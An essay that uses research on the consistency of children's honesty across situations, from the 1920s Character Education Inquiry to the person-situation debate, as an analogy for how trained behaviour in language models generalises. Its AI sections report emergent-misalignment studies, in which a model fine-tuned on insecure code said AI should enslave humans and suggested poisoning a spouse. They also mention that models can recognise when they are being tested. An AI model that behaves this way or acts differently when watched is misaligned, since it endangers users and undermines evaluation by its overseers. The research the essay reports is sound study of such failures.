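# Consistency of Human Virtue Across Situations as an Analogy for Trained AI Character

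## What it means for character to be consistent

Consistency of character is the degree to which someone shows the same trait, such as honesty, in different kinds of situation. Psychologists have measured it since the 1920s, when researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat in several settings and compared the results. Moral philosophers have since argued over what the measurements mean for the idea of virtue. More recently, AI researchers have taken up a similar question. Developers train language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, to behave well, and want to know how far the good behaviour extends across different situations.

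A child who learns not to copy from her neighbour in arithmetic tests may also keep an honest score in a game, or hand back the extra coin when a shopkeeper gives her too much change. She may instead have learned a habit limited to the classroom. Similarly, a company might train a model to be truthful about health, for instance by rewarding it for correcting an unsupported medical claim. The model may then be truthful about law, or about whether the computer program it has just written works, or it may have learned a habit limited to medical conversations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They rewarded an OpenAI model for good behaviour in conversations about health alone and then tested it on other subjects, including programming.

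### Stability over time and consistency across situations

Stability over time means showing the same behaviour when the same kind of situation recurs. A child who never copies her neighbour's answers in a year of Friday tests is stable. Consistency across situations means showing the same trait in different kinds of situation. The child's honesty on tests does not guarantee that she will be honest in a game or a shop.

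The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) uses temperance to illustrate the difference between stability and consistency. A woman who eats moderately each time she goes to a restaurant shows stability. To be consistent, she must also be moderate at home and at airports, alone and with friends, and in drink and sex as well as food. The philosopher John Doris's definition of a global trait requires both stability and consistency. He uses the term "local trait" for a disposition that is reliable only within one narrow kind of situation. A child who never copies in arithmetic but cheats at everything else has a local trait.

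Whether two situations count as the same kind depends partly on who is judging. The psychologist Walter Mischel distinguished the features of a situation that an outsider would list, such as the place and the event, from those that mean something to the person in it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man hears criticism of himself at the bowling alley and at the office, and defends himself in the same way because the two occasions are alike to him. For honesty, the harder case is probably the reverse, where situations look alike to an outsider but differ to the person in them. A child may treat two arithmetic tests quite differently if the teacher leaves the room during one.

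### Average level, ranking and profile

Even with the situations settled, people use the word "consistent" for three different facts about behaviour:

- The average level is how often a person, a group or a model behaves well over a set of situations.
- Rank-order consistency is whether those who behave better than others in one situation also do so in another.
- An if–then profile is a person's stable pattern of behaving one way in situation A and another way in situation B.

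A group's average score on a trait can change without any change in how its members rank. *Personality Development*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, gives the example of three hypothetical children who score 20, 40 and 60 for agreeableness and then, as young adults, 40, 60 and 80. Each has gained 20 points, so their ranking is the same.

The invented figures below extend the idea to honesty in two situations. Four children each get ten chances to cheat in an arithmetic test and ten more in a game they score themselves, both before and after a term of lessons about honesty. Each number is how many chances a child passed up. The last two columns show two alternative results after the lessons.

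| Child | Arithmetic, before | Game, before | Arithmetic, after | Game, after (ranking kept) | Game, after (ranking scrambled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Clara | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| David | 5 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

In both endings, every child cheats less than before, and the class average in the game rises from 2.5 to 6.5. A head teacher asking whether the class had become more honest would therefore get the same answer from either column, but someone choosing a child to keep the score would not. If the ranking holds, David is the safest choice in both settings. If it is scrambled, Ben is the most honest player despite coming third in arithmetic, and Clara falls from second in arithmetic to last in the game.

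So a finding about rankings does not settle a question about averages. Suppose researchers report that children's honesty in tests barely predicts their honesty in games, meaning that those who are honest in tests are not much more honest than their classmates in games. Lessons about honesty in tests might still make the whole class more honest in games. To find out, researchers would have to teach some children and not others. This matters for the comparison with AI because much of the classic human evidence concerns rankings, while training experiments mostly compare a model's average behaviour with that of a model without the training.

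Clara's scores in the scrambled ending, 8 in arithmetic and 5 in the game, might be chance or might be typical of her. If she cheated at the game but not in arithmetic every term, she would look inconsistent but be easy to predict. Psychologists used to average such patterns away. *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* criticises this practice, arguing that the pattern is itself a stable fact about the person. Mischel and his colleagues looked for such patterns at a summer treatment camp, where they recorded children's aggression when a peer teased or approached them and when an adult warned them. One boy was unlikely to answer teasing with verbal aggression, but another child responded differently. An observer has to see a child in each situation several times to establish a pattern, because a single set of scores like Clara's could be chance.

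These measures can be applied to language models, but they need an adjustment because a single model has nothing to be ranked against. In *Stick to your role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) instructed each model to play dozens of characters, 60 of them from Tolkien's fiction, and checked whether the characters kept the same ranking on a given value, such as benevolence, when the topic of conversation changed. Other researchers rank different models against each other. In both cases, the correlation describes the population the researcher chose and is weak evidence of how well any one member behaves.

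### What a correlation looks like in practice

Researchers usually express rank-order consistency as a correlation coefficient, *r*. To compute it for the four children, we subtract the class average on a test from each child's score and divide the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. We do the same for the other test, multiply each child's two results together, and average the products. If the ranking holds after the lessons, the products for Anna, Ben, Clara and David are 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8, which average 1. If the ranking is scrambled, the products are 0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0.6, which average 0. The coefficient runs from −1, where high scores on one test go with low scores on the other, through 0, where the scores have no linear relation, to +1. Because the first step subtracts the class average, *r* does not reflect the class's overall improvement.

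An average of products is hard to picture, as Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, complain, and they recommend turning it into a probability. Pick two children at random and note which of them was more honest in arithmetic. If the scores on the two tests jointly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the chance that the same child was also more honest in the game is

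1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. East Carolina University's *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, a teaching handout, tabulates the results. At *r* = .2 the chance is 56%, which is not much better than tossing a coin. At .5 it is 67%, or two pairs in three. At .8 it reaches 80%, and even then one pair in five comes out the wrong way round. For comparison, the heights of fathers and sons in Karl Pearson's data from 1896 correlate at .40, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time.

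Psychologists disagree about whether such values are small. Critics of personality traits argued that behaviour in one situation seldom correlates with behaviour in another above .30, or at most .40, and that traits therefore matter little. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* replies that a correlation of .40 yields correct predictions 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (This is higher than the 63% for fathers and sons because the calculation uses two yes-or-no variables, each split evenly, instead of graded scores.) The same chapter notes that a weather station's elevation correlates with its average temperature at only −.34, although elevation clearly matters to temperature. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* counts .20 as a medium effect and .30 as a large one, and treats a reported .40 or more as probably a gross overestimate. These standards are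 sensible for psychology at large, but at *r* = .2 a teacher trying to pick the more honest of two children will still be right 56% of the time.

### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen dataset, often of requests paired with answers for the model to imitate. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives the example of a medical model that developers fine-tune to look for diagnostic markers in radiology scans.

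Reinforcement learning doesn't use example answers. The model produces responses, a grader (often another program) scores them, and training makes the kinds of response that score well more likely. It can reinforce bad behaviour as well as good. In an experiment from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the grader rewarded a model for giving incorrect information.

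A held-out test differs from the training data, so it can show whether what the model learned carries over. For a model trained to be truthful about health, a new set of health questions is a near test, like next Friday's arithmetic test. A programming task that offers a chance to cheat is a distant test, like the game. Jagadeesh and colleagues used both kinds, but only the distant tests bear on consistency across situations.

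### The insecure-code experiment

An accidental finding raised the question for AI. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, reported that bad training on a narrow task had made language models misbehave widely. The journal *Nature* published an extended version the following January, titled *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The code was not labeled as flawed, and the data contained nothing about violence, politics or the place of AI in the world.

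The model learned to write insecure code and did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). It also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. When researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humans. When they posed as a wife fed up with her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers gave the name "emergent misalignment" to broad bad behaviour that appears in a model after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples.

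The model misbehaved on a wide range of questions, but inconsistently. On a selected set, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. Quanta Magazine reports a rate of 5.9% on a larger set. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, remarked that the same model sometimes gives a nice response and sometimes a malicious one. It refused to give the team a napalm recipe but gave malicious answers to innocuous questions. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked for code. Some other models gave misaligned responses in as many as half of cases.

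The training raised GPT-4o's average level of misbehaviour in areas far from programming. It seems to have produced a strong habit within programming and a weak tendency to misbehave in many other situations. This is not a global trait of malice, since a person who behaved badly on one occasion in seventeen would hardly count as reliably wicked. But even this weak tendency is more than we would expect if the effects of training were purely local.

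Later work has mostly confirmed the effect but found it less regular. OpenAI trained a model to give wrong advice on car maintenance, and when asked for ways to make money quickly, the model first suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it holds across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, although its cause remains in dispute. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as broad but uneven across test questions. The most serious reservation comes from *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. This sensitivity does not rule out a real spread, but the size of the effect in any one experiment may partly reflect incidental features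 of the dataset. A careful experimenter would vary those features before attributing the effect to the moral content of the examples.

If narrowly bad examples can make a model broadly worse, narrowly good ones might make it broadly better. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this converse effect emergent alignment. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to train a model on good behaviour in one area and show that it behaves better on average in held-out tests of other areas. They would also need a model with room to improve. The original GPT-4o gave practically no misaligned answers to Betley's questions, so good training would have had little room to improve its score. Del Pinal and colleagues chose a more suitable model, which had been trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests.

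## The honesty tests given to schoolchildren in the 1920s

Most American educators in the 1920s assumed that honesty was a single trait, and that a child who learned it in the classroom would also be honest at home, on the playground and eventually in business. William Kilpatrick, a professor at Teachers College, Columbia University, told a Chicago conference in 1928 that once a school had built such traits, "the appropriate conduct will carry itself". At the same conference, the psychologist Mark May argued that habits are specific and transfer only to situations that share elements with the one where they were learned. May drew on three years of test results, as Fairchild (2006) recounts in *Character Education in the United States*.

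The results came from the Character Education Inquiry. Biola University's biographical article *Hugh Hartshorne* traces the Inquiry to the Religious Education Association, which wanted to know how teachers taught religion to the young and with what effect. The Association asked for money from the Institute of Social and Religious Research, funded largely by John D. Rockefeller Jr. In January 1923, twelve specialists in education, religion and psychology met in New York and advised the Institute to measure children's conduct by "the objective methods of the laboratory".

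Teachers College housed the project, and Edward Thorndike, the country's leading educational psychologist, supervised it. Its directors were Hugh Hartshorne, a minister and professor of religious education, and May, who had trained under Thorndike and studied the intelligence tests given to American soldiers. Hartshorne and May worked from 1924 to 1929 and published three volumes, the last two with co-authors: *Studies in Deceit* (1928), *Studies in Service and Self-Control* (1929) and *Studies in the Organization of Character* (1930).

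The deceit studies covered 10,865 pupils. Most were aged 8 to 16, and about a quarter attended private schools. They came from 23 populations, including an orphanage, a village school and a school in a crowded immigrant district. Over five years the researchers gave more than 170,000 tests. *Vindicating virtue* (Croom, 2014) counts 33 different tests of behaviour, but most children took only some of them. The average pupil spent four hours on the deceit tests, and only about 900 children, in three populations, went through the full six-day programme.

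### Rules for a fair test

Hartshorne and May first reviewed more than thirty existing tests of deception, some of which relied on changes in breathing or blood pressure. They then drew up ten criteria for a good test. The situation should be natural, and every child should have the same opportunity to cheat. No child should face more temptation than in ordinary life. The result should show clearly whether the child had cheated and how much.

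A test also needed "low visibility", meaning that it should not make the children suspicious. A child who knows that someone is testing her honesty will probably behave better, and AI researchers now have the same difficulty with models that recognise tests. But the examiner was also supposed to avoid deceiving the children. These two criteria conflict, and Hartshorne and May conceded that no technique met all ten. In practice, they were not fully open with the children, so that the tests would stay hidden.

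### How the researchers caught cheating

They first tried to detect copying by printing two slightly different versions of a short test and handing them out so that no pupil sat next to, in front of or behind someone with the same version. Anyone who copied from a neighbour would copy wrong answers. They tried this on a group of sixth graders and two large university classes, but even with the seating plan they could not be sure who had copied, so they abandoned the method.

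Duplicating the papers worked much better. An examiner took over from the teacher, gave the class a test and collected the papers, and the researchers secretly recorded every answer. At a later session the children got their own papers back, unmarked, with an answer key, and scored themselves while the examiner left them alone. One of these tests asked for the meanings of 120 words. If a girl had originally chosen "unsound" as the meaning of "astute", but her paper came back with the key's answer, "shrewd", the researchers knew that she had changed it. They counted the changes to measure how much each child had cheated.

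Other tests detected cheating by looking for results that were too good to be true. Children had to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut, and the puzzle was so hard that success suggested they had peeped. With one set of wooden blocks, the researchers put the chance of succeeding three times in a row without looking at 1 in 4,096, or 1 in 16 on each attempt. If all 10,865 pupils had tried it honestly, only two or three would have succeeded all three times by luck. But this test could not detect a child who peeped and still failed.

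The double-testing method gave each child two equivalent tests, one with a chance to cheat and one under supervision. In the speed tests, for example, children could add to their work while they were supposed to be correcting it. A large gap between the two scores suggested cheating. A small gap might only mean that the child had a bad day, so the method gave weaker evidence about any one pupil than an altered answer did.

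To test for stealing, the researchers gave each pupil a box of puzzles that also contained a dime. The examiner showed the class another puzzle that used a dime, but did not ask them to solve it and never mentioned the coins in the boxes. The pupils then returned their boxes to a large container at the front of the room. The researchers had numbered the boxes to match the seating plan, so they could tell who had kept the dime. They wanted a child who kept it to feel that she was taking money from a particular person or institution, not just being clever.

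The researchers tested lying partly by asking the children later whether they had cheated. Only pupils who had cheated had a reason to lie about it, so the answers were bound to be related to the cheating results. The researchers also asked about everyday good and bad conduct, which gave children a chance to win approval by lying.

The battery included 22 chances to cheat in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in work done at home. It also included two chances to steal money, one to steal small articles, and 46 questions that a child could answer falsely. Most of the evidence on cheating therefore comes from classroom work, and only one test covers cheating at home.

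### Tests of service and self-control

For the second volume, the researchers devised similar tests of generosity, cooperation, persistence and resistance to temptation. In one, each child received a pencil case containing ten articles, as a present from a friend of the school. The teacher then passed on a suggestion that the children could give some or all of the articles to pupils elsewhere who had none. The children put their gifts in envelopes. The giving seemed anonymous, but the researchers had marked the articles and could trace each one.

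To test persistence, an examiner read an adventure story aloud as far as the climax, then handed out the ending in hard-to-read print, with the words run together and later with capitals scattered through them. The researchers recorded how long each child kept trying to read it. To test resistance to temptation, they put a small combination safe on every desk during a long written test. The safe held a penny for anyone who could open it, but the children were not to touch it until the other tests were over. The examiner collected papers six times and noted each time whether the dial had moved.

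### How well one test predicted another

In these records, children who behaved better than others on one test were only slightly more likely to do so on another. Croom gives the average correlation between any two tests as about .20, and as .23 for altruism. With a correlation that low, using one test to guess which of two children will be more honest on another is only a little better than tossing a coin.

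Two tests agreed better when they offered the same kind of opportunity to cheat, such as two school tests marked from an answer key, than when one was a school test and the other a game or a contest. May's theory of shared elements predicts this pattern. But we would also expect it if children had a general tendency towards honesty and each kind of test measured that tendency along with something else, such as skill at the task or interest in the prize.

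Some children were much more consistent than the average suggests. In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1927), a collection of their progress reports, Hartshorne and May compared two groups of 25 children. One group came from an institution for children of broken homes and had cheated at three out of four chances across more than twenty tests. The other group, mostly or entirely from a private school, had not cheated on any of ten tests. They chose these children because they were extreme, so the comparison does not show how common such children were.

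Changing the setting could greatly change the average level of cheating. TIME reported that when May tested 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan, 3% cheated when teachers watched closely and 80% did when teachers left the room or paid little attention. The pupils passed notes, made signs and copied. May blamed the examination system more than the children, and said that to some of them passing was "a matter of life and death".

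Those figures show that most of these pupils would cheat when they could easily get away with it. People often have such figures in mind when they say that the situation matters more than the child, but the figures do not show whether the pupils' ranking changed. The seven or so children who cheated under supervision might also have cheated most when the teacher was gone, in which case rank-order consistency would have been high despite the jump in the average. We also do not know how the 20% who did not cheat differed from the rest.

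### Why classmates cheated alike

A child's classroom also mattered. The researchers selected ten classes of about 25 pupils with similar average intelligence and compared how much each class cheated on the speed tests. If the children had been sorted into classes by chance, the class averages would still have differed a little. The expected spread is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the class size. For cheating this was 5.24 points, but the actual spread was 12.96, about two and a half times as large. For intelligence the actual spread was slightly smaller than chance would produce.

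We can turn these figures into a rough correlation between classmates by comparing the excess spread between classes with the total spread among children:

(12.96² − 5.24²) / (12.96² − 5.24² + 25 × 5.24²) ≈ .17

This is nearly as high as the average correlation of .20 between two tests taken by the same child. This suggests that you could predict how much a pupil would cheat on a speed test almost as well from a randomly chosen classmate's cheating on it as from the pupil's own behavior on some other test. Ten classes are a small sample, so the exact value deserves little weight.

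Hartshorne and May suggested that a tradition within the group, the teacher or the school system might be responsible, or all three. But the classes also had different children in them. The Inquiry found that children's social and economic background was related to their honesty, and matching the classes on intelligence would not have removed that difference. To separate the influence of the class from the selection of its members, researchers would have had to assign children to classes at random or follow them as they changed classes.

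### Knowing what is right and doing it

If honesty depended on understanding, children who knew more about right and wrong should have cheated less. The researchers devised a series of written tests to find out whether they did. One contained 100 true-or-false statements, such as "Good marks are chiefly a matter of luck." Another described small dilemmas, such as one in which Helen notices that nearly everyone in the class is cheating on a test and cheats too, and asked whether the action was right, excusable or wrong.

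The answers were hard to score because ethical questions have no agreed answers. Hartshorne and May consulted sixty graduate students in education but were not always satisfied with the students' judgments. One question concerned a boy who sees a bully strike a smaller child and knocks the bully down. Although 45% of the graduate students and 85% of one sixth-grade class called this right, Hartshorne and May scored "wrong" as the best answer. A high score therefore partly measured agreement with two high-minded professors, so a weak link between these scores and conduct is less surprising than it would be if the tests had measured moral understanding directly.

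Individual children's knowledge scores were only weakly linked to their cheating. For cheating with an answer sheet, the correlations mostly lay between −.15 and −.26, and for cheating on the speed tests, none was stronger than −.18. The minus sign means that children who knew more cheated less. In one question, John cheats to help his class win a contest for high grades. Of the 299 children who called this wrong, 216 (72%) had cheated at least once on the answer-sheet tests. Only 14 children called it right, and 13 of them had cheated.

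Hartshorne and May then looked for questions that might identify cheaters. They chose the ones that the 25 most dishonest and 25 most honest children had answered differently, and the new scoring separated the two groups well. But they suspected that they were "stacking the deck", since some differences will turn up by chance among hundreds of questions. So they tried the same questions on the most and least honest children in a fresh population of 500. This time the difference in knowledge scores was too small to rule out chance by their threshold, although one group had cheated far more than the other.

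Nearly all the correlations between knowledge and cheating were stronger for classroom averages than for individual children. On the test that asked children what they would do in various situations, the correlation with answer-sheet cheating was −.18 for individuals, or −.24 after a correction for chance errors in the tests, but −.80 for the averages of 16 classrooms. Differences in intelligence explained little of the classroom correlation, which was still −.73 when intelligence was held constant. Not every test showed such a large gap between classrooms and individuals, and the estimates are imprecise because there were so few classrooms.

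Knowledge of the approved answers can predict a class's conduct much better than an individual child's. Suppose that in one school most pupils know the answers and most are fairly honest, while in another fewer know them and more cheat. The class averages for knowledge and honesty will be strongly correlated, even though within each class the children who know the answers may cheat about as often as those who don't. The result depends on how the pupils are grouped. If the researchers had assigned all the pupils to groups at random, the correlation between group averages would have been about the same as for individuals.

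Hartshorne and May concluded that some common influence was raising both the code and the conduct of certain classes without connecting the two in each child's mind. They wrote that this improvement "can hardly be regarded as growth in character". Their standard separates a child who behaves well because her class does from one who would go on behaving well in a worse class. It is a demanding standard, and a head teacher might be content with a class that cheats less for whatever reason. The Inquiry's tests could not distinguish the two kinds of children without moving them to another class.

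### The doctrine of specificity

Hartshorne and May summarised these findings in what they called the doctrine of specificity. They argued that a child's conduct depends more on the circumstances than on "any mysterious entity residing within the child". They named three influences on whether a child cheats: the nature of the situation, what she has already learned in similar situations, and her awareness of what her behaviour implies. The last two are facts about the child, so the doctrine does not attribute her conduct to her surroundings alone. On this view, she has a collection of learned habits but no general trait of honesty.

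Correlations between the honesty tests were low. If honesty were a unified trait, they should have been high, because a child who was more honest than her classmates would be so in tests, games and contests alike. Children's knowledge of right and wrong also barely predicted what they did, although teaching about ideals should improve conduct if it strengthens a unified trait. Habits learned separately in each kind of situation would explain both results, and why similar tests agreed better. Hartshorne and May illustrated this with a boy who uses one vocabulary at Sunday school, another at the dinner table and a third in the alley, and never mixes them.

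The low correlations are good evidence against a strong version of the trait theory, on which an honest child is honest nearly everywhere. They are weaker evidence that no general trait exists, because .20 is small but not zero. Julius Maller, a co-author of the second volume, soon questioned the conclusion that there was none. In places the researchers were more careful, limiting their claims about deception to "the types of situations studied", which is hard to reconcile with a verdict on whether general honesty exists. By the third volume they described children as showing little integration of character, and they recommended situations of increasing difficulty so that general principles might emerge. This suggests they thought a child could still acquire a consistent character.

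Educators also concluded from the Inquiry that honesty taught in the classroom would not carry over to other settings, and Fairchild reports this as one of its findings. But this is a claim about how teaching affects average honesty, which correlations between tests cannot establish. The researchers acknowledged that they had done "no conclusive experiments" on changing particular forms of behaviour or character as a whole. Their findings on Sunday schools and character-building clubs came from comparing children who already belonged with children who did not.

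The Inquiry recorded what thousands of children did when they thought nobody was checking, which no questionnaire could have done. It provides much less evidence of why they did it. A boy who left the dime in the box may have been honest, or may have feared a trap, or may not have noticed the coin. Hartshorne and May acknowledged that motive was "another problem". This matters if virtue requires acting for the right reasons, because two children with identical scores could have had completely different reasons. Behavior that looks inconsistent may also follow a principle. A girl who cheats to help her class but refuses to cheat for herself may be acting on one that the researchers would not have approved of.

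The temptations were also small, such as a dime, a penny in a safe or a few extra marks. Some pupils evidently cared a great deal about marks, but nothing in the tests resembles an adult's temptation to conceal a serious mistake at work or cheat a business partner. The studies included hardly any adults apart from the two university classes in the abandoned copying test. The Inquiry's data gave some reason to doubt that people become more consistent simply by getting older, since pupils became no more consistent between the fifth and eighth grades.

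A single test was also a poor measure of any one child. The dime test, for instance, gave one yes-or-no result, which a moment's inattention could reverse. Groups of tests were more reliable. The five persistence tests together had a reliability of .89, meaning that repeating the whole set would rank the children in nearly the same order. Even so, Hartshorne and May thought they would need 24 more tests to cover persistence reasonably well, and about 20 more for resistance to temptation.

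## Later statistical analyses of the honesty tests

Hartshorne and May based the doctrine of specificity on a table of low correlations, and later researchers used the same table to argue that honesty is partly a general trait. Krahé's *Personality and Social Psychology* reports that the correlations for the tests of cheating, lying and stealing ran from −.003 to .312. Hartshorne and May stressed how low the highest figure was. But if honesty in each kind of test were an entirely separate habit, the correlations would scatter around zero and about half would be negative, whereas practically none were. Children who cheated more than others in one setting tended, very slightly, to cheat more in the other settings.

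### The search for a common factor

Julius Maller, who had worked on the Inquiry, looked for a single influence behind these small positive correlations. Maller (1934), in *General and Specific Factors in Character*, borrowed a method that Charles Spearman had devised for intelligence tests. Suppose that four tests have only one thing in common, such as a general tendency to resist temptation, and that they correlate with it at .6, .5, .4 and .3. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their two figures. The first and second tests correlate at .30, the third and fourth at .12, the first and third at .24, and the second and fourth at .15. Multiplying the correlations in pairs gives the same answer both ways:

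.30 × .12 = .24 × .15 = .036

Spearman called the difference between two such products the tetrad difference. It is zero when one common factor explains all the correlations. If the first two tests also had something else in common, such as the use of an answer key, they would correlate at more than .30 and the tetrad difference would no longer be zero.

Maller applied this check to the Inquiry's measures of honesty, altruism, self-control and persistence, and found a factor common to all four. The finding went beyond a general trait of honesty, since it linked honesty on a test to giving away pencils and struggling through badly printed text. This breadth also makes the factor harder to identify. It might be good character, but self-control or a wish to please adults could produce the same correlations.

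A vanishing tetrad difference also does not prove that there is one factor. Godfrey Thomson had shown in 1916 that intelligence tests could yield the same pattern if each drew on a random sample of many small, independent abilities. Tests that drew on more of these abilities would overlap more with all the others. The argument applies equally to character, where the same correlations could come from one general disposition or from hundreds of overlapping habits. Thomson's argument is close to May's own theory that habits transfer when situations share elements.

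Roger Burton reanalyzed Hartshorne and May's honesty tests in *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963). The tests correlated positively with one another, and from this he inferred a single underlying dimension, called a general factor. Most of the variation, however, was specific to particular tests. Burton concluded that children have some general tendency to resist temptation or give in to it, but he agreed with Hartshorne and May that children do not fall into two groups, honest and dishonest.

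Such a factor can easily sound larger or smaller than it is, because the same data can be described as "a general factor explains a third of the variation" or "the tests barely correlate." If six tests all correlate with one another at .20, principal component analysis, a common way of extracting factors, assigns the largest component (1 + 5 × .20)/6, or a third, of the total variation. But each component would still get a sixth if the tests were completely unrelated, and the part of any one test that the others share is only 20%.

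The psychologist Gordon Allport had attacked the whole procedure in 1937. In Krahé's account, he argued that the low correlations show only that children did not all vary in the same way from test to test. Hartshorne and May had assumed that lying and stealing were signs of one trait in every child. But a child with plenty of pocket money might reliably lie to escape punishment and reliably not steal, because she has no reason to. Allport wanted researchers to find out which situations were alike for each child before judging whether she was consistent. His objection is sound about individuals, but the child in this example still lacks a general trait of honesty.

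### How much of the variation belongs to the child

Nelson, Grinder and Mutterer (1969) gave 106 sixth-graders six temptation tests. Differences between children, averaged over the tests, accounted for 15–26% of the variation in behaviour, and differences between tests, averaged over the children, accounted for 13–14%. The rest was a mixture of chance and statistical interaction, which here means that particular children found particular tests more tempting than their general level of honesty would suggest.

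These figures agree well with the Inquiry's average correlation of about .20 between tests. A test that tempts every child more does not change the children's ranking, so we can set the 13–14% aside. Differences between children then account for 17% to 30% of the remaining variance, which under the usual assumptions implies an average correlation of .17 to .30 between two tests.

The tests in this study accounted for no more of the variation than the children did, although people sometimes summarise such research by saying that the situation matters more than the person. That result depends on which tests the researchers chose. May's Manhattan pupils cheated far more when teachers left the room, and a study that included both conditions would have attributed far more of the variation to the situation. The large share that neither the tests nor the children explained is also ambiguous because,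 as with Clara's scores, a boy's lapse on one of the six tests may reflect a lasting weakness for that kind of temptation or only chance.

### Mischel's challenge

Interest in the question revived in 1968, when Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*. The critics' claim that correlations between situations seldom exceed .30 came from his review of studies of many traits, and he said the same of correlations between personality questionnaires and behaviour. According to Krahé, he made an exception for some intellectual abilities. The low correlations from the honesty tests were therefore typical, and could not be explained by something peculiar to schoolchildren or cheating.

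According to W. W. Norton, the argument that followed occupied many personality psychologists for more than two decades. Mischel later wrote that researchers since Hartshorne and May had been looking in the wrong places. They had assumed that personality would appear as a stable ranking of individuals on each trait, but they kept failing to find one. Mischel then looked for personality in if–then profiles instead.

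Mischel's critics had to explain what Krahé calls the consistency paradox. Most people are convinced that their friends are consistently kind or unreliable, and they often predict their behaviour correctly, yet systematic research kept finding little consistency. One possible explanation is that people see their friends hundreds of times, while the researchers correlated one act with another.

### What averaging does

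The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that a single act is like a single question on an examination. Any one answer depends on luck and on the peculiarities of the question, but these effects tend to cancel out over many questions. On this view, a trait is a tendency that holds over many situations, so researchers should average, or aggregate, many acts before deciding whether it exists.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the effect of averaging. Suppose that we give a class *k* honesty tests, that every pair of tests correlates at *r*, and that the scores on each test have a variance of 1. We add up each child's scores. Then we do the same with a second battery, or set, of *k* similar tests. Each of the *k* tests in the first battery correlates at *r* with each of the *k* in the second, so the covariance of the two totals is *k*²*r*. The variance of each total is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*,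 where the first term comes from the tests themselves and the second from the correlations between them. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the totals:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The reliability of a battery of tests rises with the number of tests. If the tests correlate with one another at *r* = .20, a battery of five has a reliability of .56 (1.0/1.8), and a battery of ten has .71 (2.0/2.8). This is because a child's general tendency affects every score in the same direction, while influences specific to single tests partly cancel out.

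In *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity* (1983), Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley applied this reasoning to the Character Education Inquiry. They reported that single tests correlated at only about .20, while whole batteries of tests correlated at .50 to .60. The formula predicts roughly this difference. For example, the altruism tests correlated with one another at .23 on average, and the formula gives .60 for five such tests.

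Rushton and his colleagues also reported that the altruism battery correlated at .61 with the children's reputation for altruism among people who knew them. This is better evidence for a trait than agreement between two batteries, because the reputation comes from a different source. Trait critics had argued that people who rate someone's character impose a consistency that is not in the behaviour. That would poorly explain this correlation, since the battery recorded what the children did when they thought nobody could trace it to them. But the figure is for altruism and does not show that a reputation for honesty is as accurate. And if the reputation came from teachers and classmates, it was based on conduct at school, where most of the testing also took place.

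### Why a single act stays hard to predict

Averaging a child's results across tests makes her average predictable, but it helps much less in predicting any one act. Suppose that two tests share only a common factor and that each correlates with it equally. Their correlation with each other is then the square of their correlation with the factor. If the tests correlate at .20, each correlates with the factor at √.20, or about .45. Even someone who knew a child's general honesty perfectly could therefore predict her result on one further test with a correlation of no more than about .45.

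The table shows how slowly real test batteries approach this limit if all tests correlate at .20. As before, each percentage is the chance of correctly picking the more honest of two children, converted from a correlation.

| Tests in the battery | Correlation with a second battery of the same size | Same child more honest | Correlation with one new test | Same child more honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
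| 1 | .20 | 56% | .20 | 56% |
| 5 | .56 | 69% | .33 | 61% |
| 10 | .71 | 75% | .38 | 62% |
| 20 | .83 | 81% | .41 | 63% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 100% | .45 | 65% |

A teacher who had given two children twenty honesty tests could say fairly confidently which of them would cheat less over the next twenty temptations. She would be right about the next single temptation 63% of the time, barely better than with five tests. More testing could never raise her accuracy above 65%, because four-fifths of the variation in results on a single new test is unrelated to general honesty.

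Writers who cite the reliability of .71 against Mischel tend not to mention this limit. Whether it matters depends on the decision. A teacher choosing a class treasurer for the year cares about the sum of many small acts, and a good battery of honesty tests would help her. It would help her very little in choosing a child to carry one envelope of money across the street, and counting the money in front of the child might be a better way to prevent theft.

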